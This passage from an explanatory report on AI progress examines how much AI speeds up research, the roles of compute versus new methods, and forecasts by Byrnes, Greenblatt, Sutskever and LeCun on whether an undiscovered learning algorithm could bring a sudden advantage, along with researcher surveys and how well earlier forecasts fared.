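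The two findings are compatible. If Claude's 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed of research this way. This calculation is crude, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time. Experiments also use most of the compute that AI companies buy, and they do not finish sooner just because an AI system planned them.

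The software company's experience also shows why the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of productivity. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, yet developers were producing only about twice as many as before, and AI may have caused less than half of that increase. The rise from under 1% to 26% at Anthropic still matters, because the limit on overall speedup under Amdahl's law rises quickly once AI does most of a job.

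### Better methods, more compute, or speed

A compact innovation would be a better method, as distinct from more compute or more copies of a model, which any developer can buy or run. Most of the advantages described above come from a mix of these causes.

Reasoning models have gained the most from a better method. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much, so a rival could benefit from the idea with less compute than OpenAI used. But about half of the early efficiency gain came from longer thinking rather than from the new training itself.

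OpenAI later kept first place partly because its Pro models use more compute per answer than the ordinary versions. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.5, a larger gap than several of those between successive leaders. Without the Pro models in the ranking, Claude Fable 5 would have taken first place in June 2026.

Ho thinks compute matters most over longer periods in determining which companies can compete at the top, though he stresses that his evidence is limited. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. He doubts that copying and clever engineering can make up for a gap that large. However, the companies with the most compute also developed modern language models and reasoning training, and some methods work better at larger scale. Comparing companies therefore can't show how much compute and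 better methods each contributed.

The faster progress since 2024 raises the same problem. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will fall again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending. While that share was small, developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning many times over without a larger total budget, but once it is large, that spending can grow only as fast as the budget. On this account, one new method sped up progress for a few years by giving developers a productive new use for compute, and part of the acceleration is temporary.

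He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from the effect of using AI more, but could not, because each new model arrived while developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI. When the researchers tested a false release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The developers may also have learned to use the tools better. The tools are less likely to have learned from the developers, since Epoch AI found little sign that models improve when they play the same complex board game repeatedly.

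The company's spending on its main AI tool rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so each additional pull request was becoming more expensive. But if a developer costs $15,000 a month, $856 adds only about 6% to that cost, while the main estimate of the gain in output is 46%.

Speed and copying probably matter most in work such as searching for security flaws, because a company can run many copies of a model on different parts of a program at once. Those copies are worth running only if the model can find flaws that people have missed. Disclosures rose after a better model became available and organisations began using it on a large scale, so it is unclear from the number of disclosed flaws alone how much of the increase came from the model's ability and how much from the number of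 copies.

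## Researchers' judgements on whether large insights remain

Measuring existing systems can't show what ideas are still undiscovered. Researchers who have worked on learning algorithms for years may have a better sense of what is missing, and their opinions deserve weight if they give good reasons or have made accurate forecasts in the past. Several prominent researchers think that language models lack something fundamental, but they disagree about what would happen once somebody found it.

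### Byrnes's forecast

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that a new kind of AI will go from unimpressive to far superhuman within about two years. According to Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes trained as a physicist, has spent five years studying neuroscience, and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%. Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to improve smoothly until they are superintelligent.

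Byrnes claims that the brain's cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. As evidence, he cites the cortex's similar structure throughout, the small size of the genome and the state of neuroscience. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do, and simulations based on them have no practical use. He argues that a correct and complete theory would allow a simulation that could see, speak and invent. Byrnes thinks language models will never be able to do some things that groups of people can, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help. In his view, a machine with the brain's algorithm could learn to do this by itself, just as a person can take up industrial design without anyone redesigning the human brain.

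He then argues that such a machine would need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a mind as capable and as fast as a person's, and could even train it. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his estimate implies at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each running at its full speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second, could do that in a little over three weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

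Finally, Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research to separate the first impressive version from a superhuman one. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by other forecasters, assumes millions. He reasons that language models became useful early by imitating human writing, which also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. He thinks any obstacle to superintelligence would also stop it from doing intellectual work that language models can't. Once it could do such work, developers could quickly make it larger and faster, and run many copies. He therefore expects the whole rise to superintelligence to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run might be enough. This would not require AI systems to improve themselves.

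Byrnes concedes that people rarely miss a hugely profitable breakthrough for many years. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the theory of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These cases show that people can miss simple ideas for years, but no industry as large as today's AI industry was looking for them.

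The later steps don't follow from the first, because a simple algorithm may need an enormous amount of compute, and the Transformer's advantage came mostly at large scale. Byrnes bases his compute figure on his own views about what the brain calculates, and his figure of 30 person-years is a rough guess.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks a new method may well arrive, but that people would first build a worse version of it and run it on far more compute. He expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The rise in capability would also be more gradual if developers combined an early version with language models, or trained it to imitate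 people on a huge scale, which they could do even if brains don't learn that way.

He doubts that a simple core means quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years of research to reach their present level.

Greenblatt also uses Byrnes's example of Go. He estimates that AlphaZero's method gained two to four standard deviations in human playing ability for each tenfold increase in compute. Improving by 5.5 standard deviations, from a skilled player to far above the best human, would then take 30 to 300 times more compute. For future AI systems at the level of top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute, which even the largest developers could not add in a few weeks.

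Byrnes replied that his forecast begins only when the new method does something impressive that language models can't. He said weaker versions might exist for years before that without attracting much attention. He also thinks imitation would hold such a system back, because people who hear something puzzling ask what it means instead of learning to repeat it. Greenblatt answered that people do learn by imitation, but from less data.

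Another commenter pointed out that evolution keeps changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that each helped on its own. If there are 20 parts, researchers might find a few, build a modest system, and need years to find the rest. A reply compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. The copy may not run until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the original through many cruder working versions.

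Byrnes's forecast is hard to test in advance because he expects the decisive method to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it matters. An obscure alternative to language models that achieves little today could be either that method or a dead end.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks before a larger group builds powerful AI. He gives a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress will come before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance that one will come before extreme superintelligence. He equates two years of progress with about 400 times more effective compute. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate the chance of such an advance.

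He also counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, since gradualists predicted it and the theory of a sudden takeoff did not. But he thinks this evidence favours gradual progress by only about two to one.

### Sutskever and LeCun

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI, and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that a new age of research had begun. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform what AI can do. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

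Sutskever thinks the main weakness of present models is that they generalise much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, while another student does very well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but our ancestors had no use for programming or advanced mathematics. Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning and not just better innate knowledge. This is plausible but not conclusive, because people may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, as they do with reading. He said he had ideas about how the better method works but could not discuss them. He added that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

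Like Byrnes, Sutskever believes that a small group can find an important idea. AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, which he says is equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, but he doesn't expect one company to keep it to itself. Its release would show rivals that a different approach works, even if they could not see how. He thinks several companies will probably build such systems around the same time, then specialise in different kinds of work. Patel argued that the first company could put a copy of its system in every job and combine what the copies learned. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but had a strong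 intuition that it would not happen. His forecast and his company both depend on new ideas being important, so he has an interest in the conclusion, just as companies with huge data centres have an interest in scaling.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes in 16,000 waking hours, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models. In later talks he assumed a lower data rate for the optic nerve, which made the two amounts about equal. The number of bytes is a poor measure of what a child learns, because much of what the eyes send is repetitive and people who are blind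 from birth develop normal intelligence.

LeCun also argues that errors build up. If each token has a probability e of making an answer permanently wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At e = 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and reasoning models often correct theirs.

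Yann LeCun proposes that AI should learn a *world model*, which predicts the effects of actions in an abstract form, and use it to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this approach. Some of his claims about the limits of language models have proved wrong. In early 2022 he said that even a far more powerful text model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models could answer such questions within about a year. That mistake is a reason to be cautious about his other claims of this kind, though it doesn't show that language models can learn everything a person can.

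### A missing idea and a sudden advantage

LeCun thinks AI needs a new approach, but he expects gradual progress from many research groups. He has dismissed the idea that someone will discover a secret, switch on a machine and have human-level AI. The table compares his expectations with those of the other three researchers.

| Researcher | Do present methods lack a major idea? | How fast would AI become superhuman? | Who would get there first? |
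|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Yes | Within two years of looking irrelevant | Probably one small group |
| Sutskever | Yes | Fast learning, but a gradual release | Several companies at about the same time |
| LeCun | Yes | Gradually | No single group |
| Greenblatt | Perhaps not | Probably six months to a few years | Probably a group with a lot of compute |

Researchers who believe a new idea is needed can therefore make very different forecasts. The idea would bring a sudden large advantage only if even an early version worked far better than existing systems on the compute its discoverer already had. That advantage would last only if rivals were also slow to copy the idea. Of the four, only Byrnes expects all of this.

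### Whether a large industry misses cheap secrets

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed whether one group could find a powerful idea that everyone else had missed. Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published the transcript. One participant, Rob Bensinger, defined a secret as important information that few or no people know and that gives its holder an advantage.

Christiano had two reasons to think that small, cheap and very valuable secrets are rare. First, it usually takes a lot of work to make any technology valuable. Second, larger rewards attract more people, who find the easy improvements. The Wright brothers had few competitors because their aeroplane was of little practical use until others had greatly improved it, so a tiny team could succeed. Christiano expected a large industry such as machine learning or semiconductors to leave far less for a small team to find.

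Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but not that they take $100 billion. He thought that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that core research teams often stop benefiting from extra people beyond about 50. He said Christiano's conclusion also required several groups to spend about $10 billion first and get useful systems for it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes one of his counterexamples, Bitcoin. A year before Bitcoin, no digital currency had used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as much trade. But Christiano's rule allows for Bitcoin, since hardly anyone was working on digital currencies at the time.

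Bensinger argued that the record of other inventions is weak evidence about AI, because a new machine's power depends on how it works, not on how important earlier machines were. He also pointed out that human intelligence had already transformed the world once. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, preferred to start from the record. If about one technology in 20 had a sudden large effect, he would give AI a 5% chance of having one and raise that estimate only for a specific reason, such as the new physics behind nuclear weapons. He saw no sign that the human brain was fundamentally different from existing neural networks. The two therefore disagreed about whether intelligence depends on a principle that present systems lack.

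Christiano's rule also depends on what counts as the field. Thousands of people work on AI, but far fewer are trying to copy the cortex's learning algorithm, so a secret could more easily remain undiscovered there. The development of reasoning models partly supports both men's views, since OpenAI had a cheap and valuable method first but kept its lead for only a few months.

### What surveys have asked

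Surveys show whether such views are common among AI researchers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early one in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts later surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published another survey in 2025.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
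|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 conference participants, members of an AI association and leading researchers | How likely is it that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 or 30 years of human-level AI? | Medians of 10% and 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Part of a survey of 738 authors | How likely is it that AI will speed up global technological progress dramatically, for example tenfold, within 2 or 30 years of human-level AI? | Medians of 20% and 80% |
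| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 300 of 2,778 authors | If AI does nearly all research and development, could feedback make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years? | 53% said there was at least about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | Will scaling up current approaches lead to artificial general intelligence? | 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely |

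Most respondents to the AAAI survey thought AI needs more than scale. The other three surveys show that researchers take very rapid change seriously, although the typical respondent doesn't expect it within two years of human-level AI. None of these questions was about whether one new method would put its discoverer far ahead. A supporter of the toolkit view could agree with the argument in the 2023 survey, since feedback does not require large ideas.

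The answers also depend heavily on wording. The 2023 respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey estimate. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and people with strong views about the future of AI may have been more likely to answer.

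### How forecasts have fared

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that over a third, whenever they were made, placed it 15 to 25 years away. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years and Sutskever's of 5 to 20 are similar, so they may partly reflect the same habit.

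More recent forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. It later checked their forecasts on four AI questions, which covered tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when an AI would first achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

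A forecaster might have underestimated progress, for example, by expecting developers to spend less on compute, failing to foresee reasoning models, or assuming that small improvements would come more slowly. Of these mistakes, only the failure to foresee reasoning models concerns a large new idea. The institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their level of worry about long-term catastrophe, so the results do not show whose broader view of AI to trust.

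In early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI reached that level in July 2025, a result that favoured Yudkowsky by two to one. But two companies reached it at the same contest, so neither had the long lead that Yudkowsky would expect from a secret insight.
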